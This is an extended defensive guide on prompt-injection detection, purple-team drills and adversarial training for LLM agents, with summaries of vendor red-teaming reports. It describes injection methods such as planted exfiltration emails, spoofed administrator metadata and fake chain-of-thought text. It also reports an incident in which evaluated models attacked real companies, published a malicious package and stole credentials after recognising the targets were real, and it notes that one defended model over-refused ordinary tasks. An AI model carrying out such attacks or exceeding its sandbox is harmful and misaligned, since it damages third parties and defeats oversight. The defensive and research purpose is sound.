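A rule can use only what the application records. For the shop's rule, the log must include the source of every text the assistant read, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the addresses in the customer's record at that moment. It also needs a session identifier to link these events and a note of whether the recipient check blocked the action.

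Published examples of logging often record less. Elastic, a maker of search and security software, describes a proxy that sits between an application and its model and records the traffic. Its sample code saves the latest message in each request and the text of the reply, along with any analysis. *LLM Security*, from the log-analysis company Splunk, describes logging prompts, responses, token counts and response times. These logs are enough for word patterns and classifiers, but the shop's rule on actions would also need tool calls and the sources of text.

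Complete logs create a privacy risk because they are a second copy of customers' emails and order details, which more employees can usually read. Elastic recommends replacing user identities with hashes, which are fixed codes computed from the originals, so that analysts can connect repeated attempts without seeing who made them. This hides the name on the account but not the personal details in the messages. Splunk found that Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal data, sometimes labelled one number as several types. To resolve the conflicting labels, Splunk sent the data, with 50 characters of context on either side, to another language model, which exposes the same details to another system.

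The shop could keep full texts for 30 days and then retain only the facts its rules use, such as the tool, the time and whether the recipient was in the record. But it could then no longer run a new text detector over old messages to look for past attacks. Privacy also limits research. Piet and colleagues built their collection from public sources because they could not test on model providers' real traffic.

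Teams can start with ready-made rules. Elastic's examples search prompts for phrases about passwords or count repeated attempts, and Elastic calls one of them "very brittle". Some also search for the model's standard refusals, which can expose a persistent attacker but misses the attempts that succeeded. Another rule flags any connection that makes more than 50 requests with more than ten distinct prompts within an hour, which might catch a crude fuzzer but not a single planted email. Splunk describes its own detections as "still theoretical" and advises users to adjust them to their systems. Both companies number their rules according to an older OWASP list, so a team that adopts them should match categories by name.

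MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary computer networks, so security staff can record both kinds of attack similarly. The shop's finding would map to indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration. If the shop labels each rule with the techniques it addresses, it can see which techniques have no rule and which have only a brittle rule that matches wording. The labels show only that a rule exists, so each entry should also give the date and result of the rule's last test.

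## Purple-team drills: procedure, and experiments on whether the findings strengthen the defence

A purple-team drill tests whether people can respond effectively after a detection rule fires. A colleague attacks the application in front of the people who would have to respond, and they take part in the drill. This can expose problems that replaying stored attacks against the rule would miss. For example, the alert may go to a mailbox that no one reads at weekends, or the person on duty may not know how to cut off the assistant's access to mail.

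The defenders know about the drill from the start, unlike in a covert red-team test. Rapid7, a security company that sells such tests, calls this format "open-book" in its guide *Purple Teaming in 2026* (2026).

Practitioners differ on whether an open exercise or a covert attack should come first. Two writing for the security-training organisation SANS would start with an open exercise, to establish basic detection and get both teams working together. The European Central Bank's scheme for testing financial companies puts it last. Under its *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), testers attack covertly for at least twelve weeks and hold the open exercise within ten weeks of finishing. A bank with established monitoring needs to learn whether its staff notice an attack they weren't warned about, which an open drill cannot test. The shop has only just written its rules, so a covert attack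 would mostly confirm that some of them don't work.

### Scope, roles and rules

The shop plans a half-day drill with one objective: within 15 minutes of the assistant trying to send a customer's order data to a stranger, the person on duty should know about it and be able to stop it. Praetorian's *What is Purple Teaming?*, a guide from another security company, recommends objectives with a time limit the team can check, and suggests testing five to ten attack techniques per exercise.

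The ECB's roles are meant for banks, but most have an equivalent in a small company.

| Role in the ECB's scheme | Task | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | Makes the decisions, manages the risks and can suspend the test | Head of engineering |
| Red-team testers | Attack, and explain what they are doing | The tester who maintains the fuzzer |
| Blue team | Detects and responds | The engineer on duty and the owner of the detection rules |
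| Threat intelligence provider | Advises on realistic scenarios | A colleague who follows published attacks |
| Test manager | Advises everyone, and can invalidate a test that breaks the scheme's requirements | Somebody from outside both teams |

The written rules state which systems the tester may attack, when the drill starts and ends, which channel both sides use, and who can stop it. They also specify which responses the defenders must carry out in full. At the shop, the engineer revokes the test assistant's mail access but only describes the message that would go to affected customers.

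A real attack could arrive during the drill. The ECB describes a procedure that would help, called "catch-and-release", in which defenders report each suspicious sign to the testers over a dedicated channel and the testers confirm or deny that it is theirs. The shop can put a different marker in every drill email, so the engineer can quickly recognise that an email without a marker did not come from the drill.

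### Choosing the scenarios

The team draws some scenarios from old findings, because those attacks have worked before, and others from published attacks and recent changes to the application. The shop picks three: the original planted email, an email that asks for a shareable link instead of a message, and an instruction that the assistant stores in memory one day and follows the next.

Ready-made lists can help fill gaps. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework V4*, a free guide from a company that sells attack-simulation software, covers the OWASP list for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS. But Rapid7 warns against just running a series of generic techniques and counting which rules fire, because this doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit the organisation's actual weaknesses. The shop's link tool, for example, isn't on any public list.

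### One attack from start to finish

Before the link attack, everyone states what they expect to happen. SCYTHE's *Empowering Cybersecurity Collaboration through PTEF* puts this step before every attack. In this drill, the defenders expect the detection rule to hold the link and the engineer's phone to ring within a minute. Writing this down keeps people from deciding afterwards that they never relied on the rule.

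At 10:05 the tester puts the email in the test copy's inbox and says so. A colleague asks the assistant to deal with the morning's complaints. No phone has rung by 10:07, when the tester opens the new link and reads out an invented customer's order history.

The defenders search the central log and find the email and the order lookup, but no record of a link. The developer who added the link tool had connected it directly to the assistant, so its calls bypass the code that applies the rule and never reach the log. The drill pauses, as Rapid7 recommends whenever defenders cannot follow an attack or lack the records they need. The developer routes the tool through the same code as the mail tool, and the tester attacks again at 10:50. This time the rule holds the link, but the alert goes to the mailbox. Somebody changes the alert's severity, and the phone rings when the tester attacks a third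 time.

In *Continuous Red Teaming*, an online handbook chapter on testing AI systems, the attackers rerun the same attack after the defenders make a fix, to confirm that the fix works. One repeat is not enough to confirm a fix against an attack email that usually fails anyway, so the shop tests the alarm separately from the assistant's resistance. To test the alarm, the tester calls the link tool directly with another customer's order, so that every repeat tests the rule. To test resistance, the harness runs the email many times after the drill. The tester also tries variants on the spot, such as the same request in French or in a product review.

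The ECB suggests walking through attacks again according to how the defence failed, and its categories fit the shop well.

| How the defence failed | Example at the shop | What the shop changes |
|---|---|---|
| The logs contained no trace | The link tool bypassed the central log | The logging |
| The logs showed the attack, but nothing detected it | A renamed field stopped the rule from matching | The rule, with a test that catches renamed fields |
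| An alert fired, but nobody handled it properly | The alert went to the unread mailbox | The routing, and the owner of the alert |
| The response did not work | The engineer closed the session, but the instruction stayed in memory | The response instructions |
| The response closed the route too late | The engineer disabled the link after the tester had read it | The timing, by holding the action before it happens |

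Some failures require a change to the application rather than a new detection rule. Rapid7 notes that attackers often work within permissions the organisation intended to grant, so a new rule leaves the underlying weakness in place. If no customer needs a public link to an order history, the shop should remove the tool's ability to create one.

Rapid7 also describes a final exercise that suits the shop. The testers recreate the whole attack without setting off any alerts, then deliberately trigger one, and the defenders try to reconstruct the rest from it. At the shop, the engineer would receive a single alert about a link and have to find the email behind it, any other customers whose data the assistant looked up, and anything the attack left in memory. This exercise would expose missing session identifiers in the log, even if every rule had fired correctly.

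By the end of the day, each failure has a stored test, a new or corrected rule where one is needed, a named owner and a date. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework* sorts failures into five types, partly to make clear who has to fix each one. Praetorian recommends a follow-up session after 30 to 60 days because later configuration changes can undo a repair.

### What to measure

The count should include only attacks in which the assistant attempted the forbidden action, because if it ignored the email, the defenders had nothing to detect. The table shows invented results from a drill with 12 such attacks.

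| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Logged | 10 of 12 |
| Detected | 7 of 12 |
| Stopped before data left | 6 of 12 |
| Median time to detect, detected attacks only | 3 minutes |
| Median time to detect, counting missed attacks as slower than any detected one | 11.5 minutes |
| Time to fix | 1, 2 and 6 days; one finding still open after 45 days |
| Old findings that work again | 2 of 40 |

Both medians come from the same data, but the first excludes the five attacks the defenders missed. They detected the other seven after 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 14 minutes. Averages of repair time have the same weakness. The sample program in *Continuous Red Teaming* calculates the mean over repaired findings only. For the shop, that mean would be three days, and it would leave out the finding that has been open for 45 days.

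That program also measures how often attacks get through by dividing findings by attempts. Its sample data has two findings in 500 attempts for one model version and two in 5,000 for the next, so the rate falls from 0.4% to 0.04% even though the number of findings stays the same. It labels both versions "hardened", including the one with a critical finding that took 14 days to fix.

A single drill is too small to show a trend. With seven of 12 attacks detected, the true detection rate could be from about 28% to 85%. SCYTHE's framework replaces pass or fail with a score from 0 (no visibility) to 5 (an automated and tuned response). The score records partial progress, such as when the logs now capture an attack but no rule detects it, but the sample is still only 12 attacks. The list of missed attacks is more useful to the shop than the percentages.

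An open drill also makes detection look faster than it normally is, because the defenders are at their desks waiting for an attack. To learn how long detection takes on an ordinary Saturday, the shop would have to send a marked attack without telling the person on duty.

### How strong the evidence for drills is

Most of the advice above rests on experience. The ECB says that its guidance, apart from the legal requirements, comes from best practice and lessons from many earlier tests. Experience is a reasonable basis for advice about roles, communication and safety, because the people who ran the tests saw what went wrong, but it doesn't establish how much a drill improves detection.

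The numerical claims are weaker. Praetorian writes, without giving a source, that organisations with regular exercises typically cut their average time to detect the attacks they practised by 40% to 60%. It also cites a 2024 study in which large companies that held quarterly exercises detected 73% more attack techniques than companies that relied on annual red-team tests, but doesn't name the study or its authors. Even if the figure is right, companies that can afford four exercises a year probably also spend more on monitoring and staff. *Continuous Red Teaming* sets a target of detecting more than 90% of simulated attacks but cites no evidence for it. It also reports that a bank and a healthcare company benefited from its approach, but names neither.

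None of these guides describes a controlled trial comparing teams that held drills with similar teams that did not. Whatever the average benefit of drills may be, the shop's drill found two real faults, a tool that bypassed the log and an alert that nobody would have read.

### Keeping the attack inside the test

Testers try to make the assistant misbehave, so its misbehaviour must not reach anyone outside the test. Besides its invented customers, the shop's test copy needs its own accounts and keys, a network that blocks outgoing connections, and a quick way to stop everything. Any of these protections can be missing without anyone noticing, as Anthropic discovered in July 2026.

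Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns tests of its models' hacking ability, not drills on an application. The models had to break into fictional systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

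Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected.

- In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but carried on.
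- Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the simulation that told developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

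The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking for them only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) describes an escape, but Anthropic says the models used a connection that was already open.

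That account comes from Anthropic, the company responsible, which was still discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR when it published. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The distinction matters less to someone setting up a test. One model stopped when it recognised a real target and another did not, so the isolation has to work however the model behaves.

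Telling the models they had no internet access did not restrain them, and it gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks the models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

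The shop's assistant has no hacking tools, so its test copy is unlikely to break into another company. A more ordinary accident is that somebody copies the live configuration and the test assistant sends real emails or pays real refunds. The team can guard against both risks by trying to break the test copy's isolation before the drill begins.

| Protection | Check before the drill |
|---|---|
| Test accounts | Use the copy's keys to request a live customer's record and a live refund; both requests must fail |
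| Invented data | Search the copy for real customers' names and for markers planted in the live data; give fictional companies names under internet endings reserved for testing, such as ".test" |
| Blocked outgoing traffic | From inside the copy, try to reach an outside machine by web, mail, name lookup and package download; every attempt must fail and raise an alert |
| Stop procedure | Start a harmless attack, have the engineer on duty stop it, and confirm that no further tool calls occur |

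One person should be responsible for these checks, even if a supplier built the environment, and should repeat them whenever it changes. Alerts are an exception to the isolation, because the drill has to reach the real phone of the person on duty. The shop can allow a one-way connection from the copy's log to its own alert system, with a label that identifies the drill.

### Training a model on the attacks that worked

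Companies that develop models can automate part of the exercise through adversarial training, in which an attacker model searches for successful injections and the developer trains the target model to resist them. Weak attacks can miss vulnerabilities. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Fixed templates never succeeded, but a trained attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time.

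RL-Hammer and PISmith are two such attackers. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a reward. For each task the attacker writes a group of injections and receives a reward r of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The method then scores each injection against its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

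If only one of 16 injections succeeds, it scores about 3.9 and each failure scores about −0.26, so training pushes the attacker strongly towards the one that worked. If all 16 fail, every score is zero, and the attacker learns as little as a fuzzer whose variants all fail.

A strong defence makes the second outcome common. RL-Hammer deals with this by training against an undefended model and a defended one together, so that some attacks succeed early on. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the attacker also copied the wording of its rare successes so closely that it stopped exploring. PISmith therefore rewards varied word choice whenever the variety falls below a set level. It also gives rare successes extra weight, up to five times the normal score in the example setting.

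Yin and colleagues judged PISmith by how often it broke defended models, and it beat all seven methods they compared it with. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether PISmith's attacks also make good training material.

### More successful attacks, weaker defence

He and colleagues ran both attackers on 560 combinations of a user's task and a malicious goal from the AgentDyn benchmark, then trained the target model on every injection that worked. They did this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each in two ways. Supervised training teaches the model to repeat the actions it took when there was no attack. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the malicious one.

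They then attacked the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three methods not used in training. ChatInject uses fixed texts that imitate the markers between speakers in a conversation. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, revise their attacks for up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of the best method against each model, and includes PIPETTE-Red, the attacker that He's team developed in response.

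| Target and attacker | Training tasks broken at least once | Injections collected | Strongest unseen attack, after reinforcement learning | Strongest unseen attack, after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
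| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE-Red | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many training tasks on Qwen3-4B as RL-Hammer did. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the model was broken on 19 of 40 test tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) after training on RL-Hammer's. If the two models were equally robust, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in fifteen. In the other three pairings of model and training method, the results for PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks, and in one of them PISmith's attacks gave the better defence. The experiment therefore does not establish that PISmith's attacks are worse training material, but it does show that doubling the number of broken tasks brought no clear improvement.

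He and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse, in which an attacker settles on a narrow set of outputs. The wording may vary while the trick stays the same, such as telling the assistant that the user's task is already finished. RL-Hammer and PISmith encourage variety, but they measure it by word choice or by the similarity of whole texts. An attacker can satisfy those measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. Training on thousands of rewordings may then teach the model to resist only one trick.

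To test this explanation, the researchers measured how well the strategies in each collection accounted for ChatInject's attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or declined. PIPETTE-Red's rose to about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. A language model assigned these scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgement. The researchers also say they have not shown that lack of variety is the only cause.

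### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE-Red changes what the attacker earns. A language model reads each successful injection and describes in general terms how it redirected the assistant, leaving out the names and account numbers of the particular task. The program converts the descriptions into embeddings and breaks them down into 32 recurring components, which serve as a dictionary of known strategies. A second language model grades how completely the dictionary explains each new attack, and the attacker receives an additional reward:

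coverage reward = success × (1 − share explained by known strategies).

If the dictionary explains only 25% of a successful attack, the attack earns a reward of 0.75. A reworded old attack earns almost nothing, and so does a strange new text that fails. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the older strategies in it, so the attacker cannot earn the reward again by reusing them.

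Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks produced the most robust model in all four comparisons. PIPETTE-Red also broke the most training tasks, so a high success rate is compatible with good training material. But besides having different rewards, the three attackers worked on different numbers of tasks per training step: 12 for PIPETTE-Red and four for each of the others. PIPETTE-Red's collection of attacks may therefore have benefited from more varied tasks as well as more varied strategies.

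### Resisting attacks without refusing work

A model can avoid obeying planted instructions by abandoning its task whenever it reads something suspicious. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks made Llama more resistant to attack, but it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks Llama completed from 39 to 15 out of 97, so the added resistance is worth little.

The second half of the system, PIPETTE-Blue, tries to avoid this. It starts from the reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the malicious one, and trains the model to make two checks in its reasoning: whether the latest tool result contains an instruction, and whether every planned action serves the user's request. It also scores individual tokens, since a single verdict on a long run doesn't reveal which step went wrong. During training the developers know exactly which text is the injection, so they can compute

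token score = log [ Pr(token | told to ignore the injection) / Pr(token | told to follow it) ].

A token with a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.1 under the second scores +1.8, and training makes that token more likely. In live use, the prompt contains neither instruction.

Most of the resistance came from the simple outcome reward, which cut ChatInject's success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the reasoning checks and token scores lowered it further, to 1.4%. They had a larger effect on task completion, raising the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.5% to 58.1%.

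The next table shows how the full system performed against the two attackers that revise their attempts. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier training-based defences.

| Model and defence | TAP succeeds | Genetic search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
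| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, its developer's own training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

The fall from 92.5% to 10.0% on GPT-OSS-20B is far too large to be chance, and the model completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. The low rates are imprecise, since a result of 5% means two of 40 tasks and the true rate could be as high as 17%. While the genetic search was attacking it, Qwen3.6-27B finished fewer of users' tasks with PIPETTE (90.0%) than without it (97.5%).

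Several conditions favoured the defence. The attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and its instructions included nothing about how PIPETTE works. The training benchmark extends AgentDojo and shares some of its tools, but none of its tasks. The choice of test tasks worked against the defence, because the researchers selected 40 on which simple attacks had already fooled the undefended Qwen3-4B. They went through the cycle only once and did not train a new attacker against the hardened model, which is how a developer would look for weaknesses that the training had introduced.

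### What this suggests for drills with people

The shop rents its model and cannot train it this way, but it can track which attack techniques it covers in its drills as well as in its monthly search. If a tester gets 30 emails past the assistant and 28 of them pretend that the task is finished, the head of engineering could ask for different techniques in the next round.

However, PIPETTE provides no evidence about how people learn. A model adjusts its weights to fit its training examples, so a narrow set of examples can produce a narrow defence. An engineer, by contrast, can write the recipient check after seeing one stolen order history, and that check doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. Repetition may also help people even though it didn't help these models. Someone who has cut off the mail tool in ten drills will probably do it faster in a real incident, even if all ten attacks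 were alike.

The shop could run a small trial by drilling only ten of its 20 detection rules, chosen at random, and having an outside tester try all 20 without warning two months later. With only ten rules in each group, a difference would have to be very large to stand out, such as nine drilled rules working against three undrilled ones. The engineers might also get better at handling alerts from all 20 rules, but the trial would miss that gain because it would measure only the repairs to particular rules.

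## What developers and other organisations report from deployed systems

Companies that train models can attack their own products on a scale the shop could not match, retrain the model on the attacks that worked, and send the new version to every user. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published accounts of this work. Unlike most of the training experiments, which used small open models, these accounts cover products in daily use. However, each company chose its own tests and which results to release.

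### The loop behind ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for injections that work on this agent.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its agent with prompt injections. Before settling on an attack, the model sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model revises the draft and tries again, usually several times. It gets better feedback than an outside attacker would, because OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outside users. According to OpenAI, the model can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

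In the published example, the attacker plants an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent finds the email and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

A new class of attacks found this way prompted a security update. OpenAI trained the agent further, focusing on attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI can use records of successful attacks to find where to improve the monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context, or other parts of the system. It can also imitate attacks it observes in the wild and put them through the same loop.

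The account shows that an automated search found a serious failure in a released product and OpenAI shipped an update in response. It omits the success rates before and after the update and the time from discovery to release, so outsiders can't judge how well or how quickly the loop works. OpenAI claims only "early promise" and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, give it narrow instructions, and check any action it asks them to confirm. The agent should ask before it sends an email, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the user in the example saw such a request. Most people would notice a resignation letter, but a wrong address on a routine message is easier to miss. Simon Willison, quoted in VentureBeat, objects to similar advice for users of Cowork, an Anthropic agent, because he thinks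 it's unfair to expect people who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious actions.

### GPT-Red and its training

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a stronger attacker, which it keeps for internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) is the company's summary, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, give the method in detail. The model learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train at the same time. One round goes roughly like this:

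1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or part of a web page.
2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender post a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. These practice attempts earn nothing.
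4. It submits a final version. Code and judge models check that the attack changes only what a real attacker could change, and an invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The defender carries on with its task, now with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task.
6. Both models update their weights, and the next round begins.

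In early trials against a single defender, GPT-Red often showed the mode collapse that PIPETTE was built to prevent. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run against nine models, attacks that broke one model did not always work on the others, so GPT-Red had learned to look for weaknesses specific to its target.

The attacker also learned to exploit its oracles. In one task, the hidden instructions banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous cases. The shop's fuzzer could do the same if its oracle treated any order number in an outgoing message as a leak. It would then collect emails that make the assistant send customers their own order details.

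OpenAI used about as much computation on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent main models. A company that rents its model can't repeat this, but it can imitate the practice stage by letting its attacker try draft attacks on a test copy of its application.

### GPT-Red against people and live agents

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers using its own copy of the scenarios from the public competition behind IPI Arena. The target was GPT-5.1, and none of the scenarios had been used in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and humans in 13%.

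This gap reflects both GPT-Red's training as an attacker and its chance to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. With the same practice tool as GPT-Red, it did much better, but still not as well as GPT-Red.

The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran showed that people can exceed 13%. Wallace's team also cautions that GPT-Red is not always better, since humans may find kinds of attack that it misses.

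OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a live product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It attacked the real agent by sending a message with false metadata, so that the message appeared to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and work on new safeguards was still under way when it published the results.

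This is a single agent, and OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts were made on the live version. But the case is close to the shop's situation, because it shows that an attacker can practise on an imitation and then succeed against the real system. An obvious fix, which needs no retraining, is for code outside the model to identify administrators by the sending account, whatever the message says, and reject price changes from everyone else.

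In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. A team could therefore start with a general-purpose model as its attacker, but that model's failure on harder tasks would be weak evidence that the agent is safe against such attacks.

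### Why the reported failure rates differ

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. The paper by Wallace and colleagues reports a success rate "below 4%" for GPT-Red's indirect injections, which is probably the same result as the 3.8%.

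OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on a revised version released in August, adds a test on known attacks. The table compares these figures with others from the paper and the announcement.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | Average over attempts, in environments kept out of training |
| "Fake Chain-of-Thought" direct injections | 4.1% in the paper; "below 10%" in the announcement | One class of attack, with a success rate of about 95% on GPT-5.1 |
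| GPT-Red's indirect injections | Below 4% | Competition scenarios; GPT-Red can practise on the model; no safeguards outside the model |
| Attacks and tasks held out of training | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test | Includes GPT-Red's strongest saved attacks and all agentic coding tasks |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% | Replayed without changes |
| Known injections in connected services | 0% | August version, at its lowest reasoning setting |

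The 0.05% is for direct injections, while the 3.8% appears to be for indirect ones. Indirect injections are probably harder to resist, because the agent can't ignore an email or web page it has to read to do its job.

The indirect test also favours GPT-Red, which can practise on the model it is about to attack and faces none of the filters and checks that a finished product would have. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out those safeguards makes the success rate higher than real attackers would achieve.

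The range from 11% to nearly 50% comes from even harder tests. OpenAI ranked some of GPT-Red's saved attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. Other tests used datasets the model had not been trained on, or agentic coding, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-5.6's injection training entirely. Some apparent failures in all these tests are grading errors, so even a perfect model might not score zero.

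The zeros at the other extreme are much less informative. The human attacks were fixed texts, and the attackers had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. Two earlier models had already resisted 99.8% of known injections in connected services, and another had resisted 100%, so the test can reveal a serious deterioration but leaves almost no room to measure an improvement.

"Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks imitate the model's own reasoning so that it treats the planted text as a conclusion it has already reached. Their success rate fell from about 95% to 4.1%. This drop is far too large to be chance and is real progress on a specific weakness, though it applies to GPT-Red's versions of the attack and may not hold for others.

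The shop's main worry is hostile email, so the under-4% figure is more relevant to it than the 0.05% figure. Neither figure predicts the shop's own risk, because the recipient check would stop some attacks that fool the model, and the shop's tools would give attackers openings that OpenAI's scenarios do not include.

### How much of the improvement comes from the training

GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its training against GPT-Red. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also contributed to each main model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without these attacks. The figures therefore show that GPT-5.6 resists the attacks better than GPT-5.1, but not how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red.

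The best evidence on cause is a smaller experiment in the paper. Wallace's team trained a smaller GPT-5 model on direct injections from three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could practise on the target, and a model that learned through self-play. The version trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This supports OpenAI's explanation in the case of direct injections, but the experiment didn't cover agents reading email or web pages.

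OpenAI says the training left GPT-5.6's general abilities intact and did not make it refuse more legitimate requests. But outsiders can't examine the refusal tests, which OpenAI designed itself.

GPT-Red also supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks, so a model could learn to recognise its attacks while remaining vulnerable to those of other attackers. Figures from a rival, Anthropic, allow a rough check. When it released Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested several companies' models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier quotes the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

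| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 46% of the time. The trends are harder to reconcile, because OpenAI reports a steady fall in successful attacks from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, while GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark.

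The training may have helped mainly against attacks like GPT-Red's, or the two tests may have used different reasoning settings. Anthropic also benefits from a table that ranks its own models first, and it may have trained them on similar attacks. Still, the lack of progress on a test that OpenAI did not run is a good reason to doubt that other attackers' success rates have fallen as much as GPT-Red's.

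### Google's reward for new techniques

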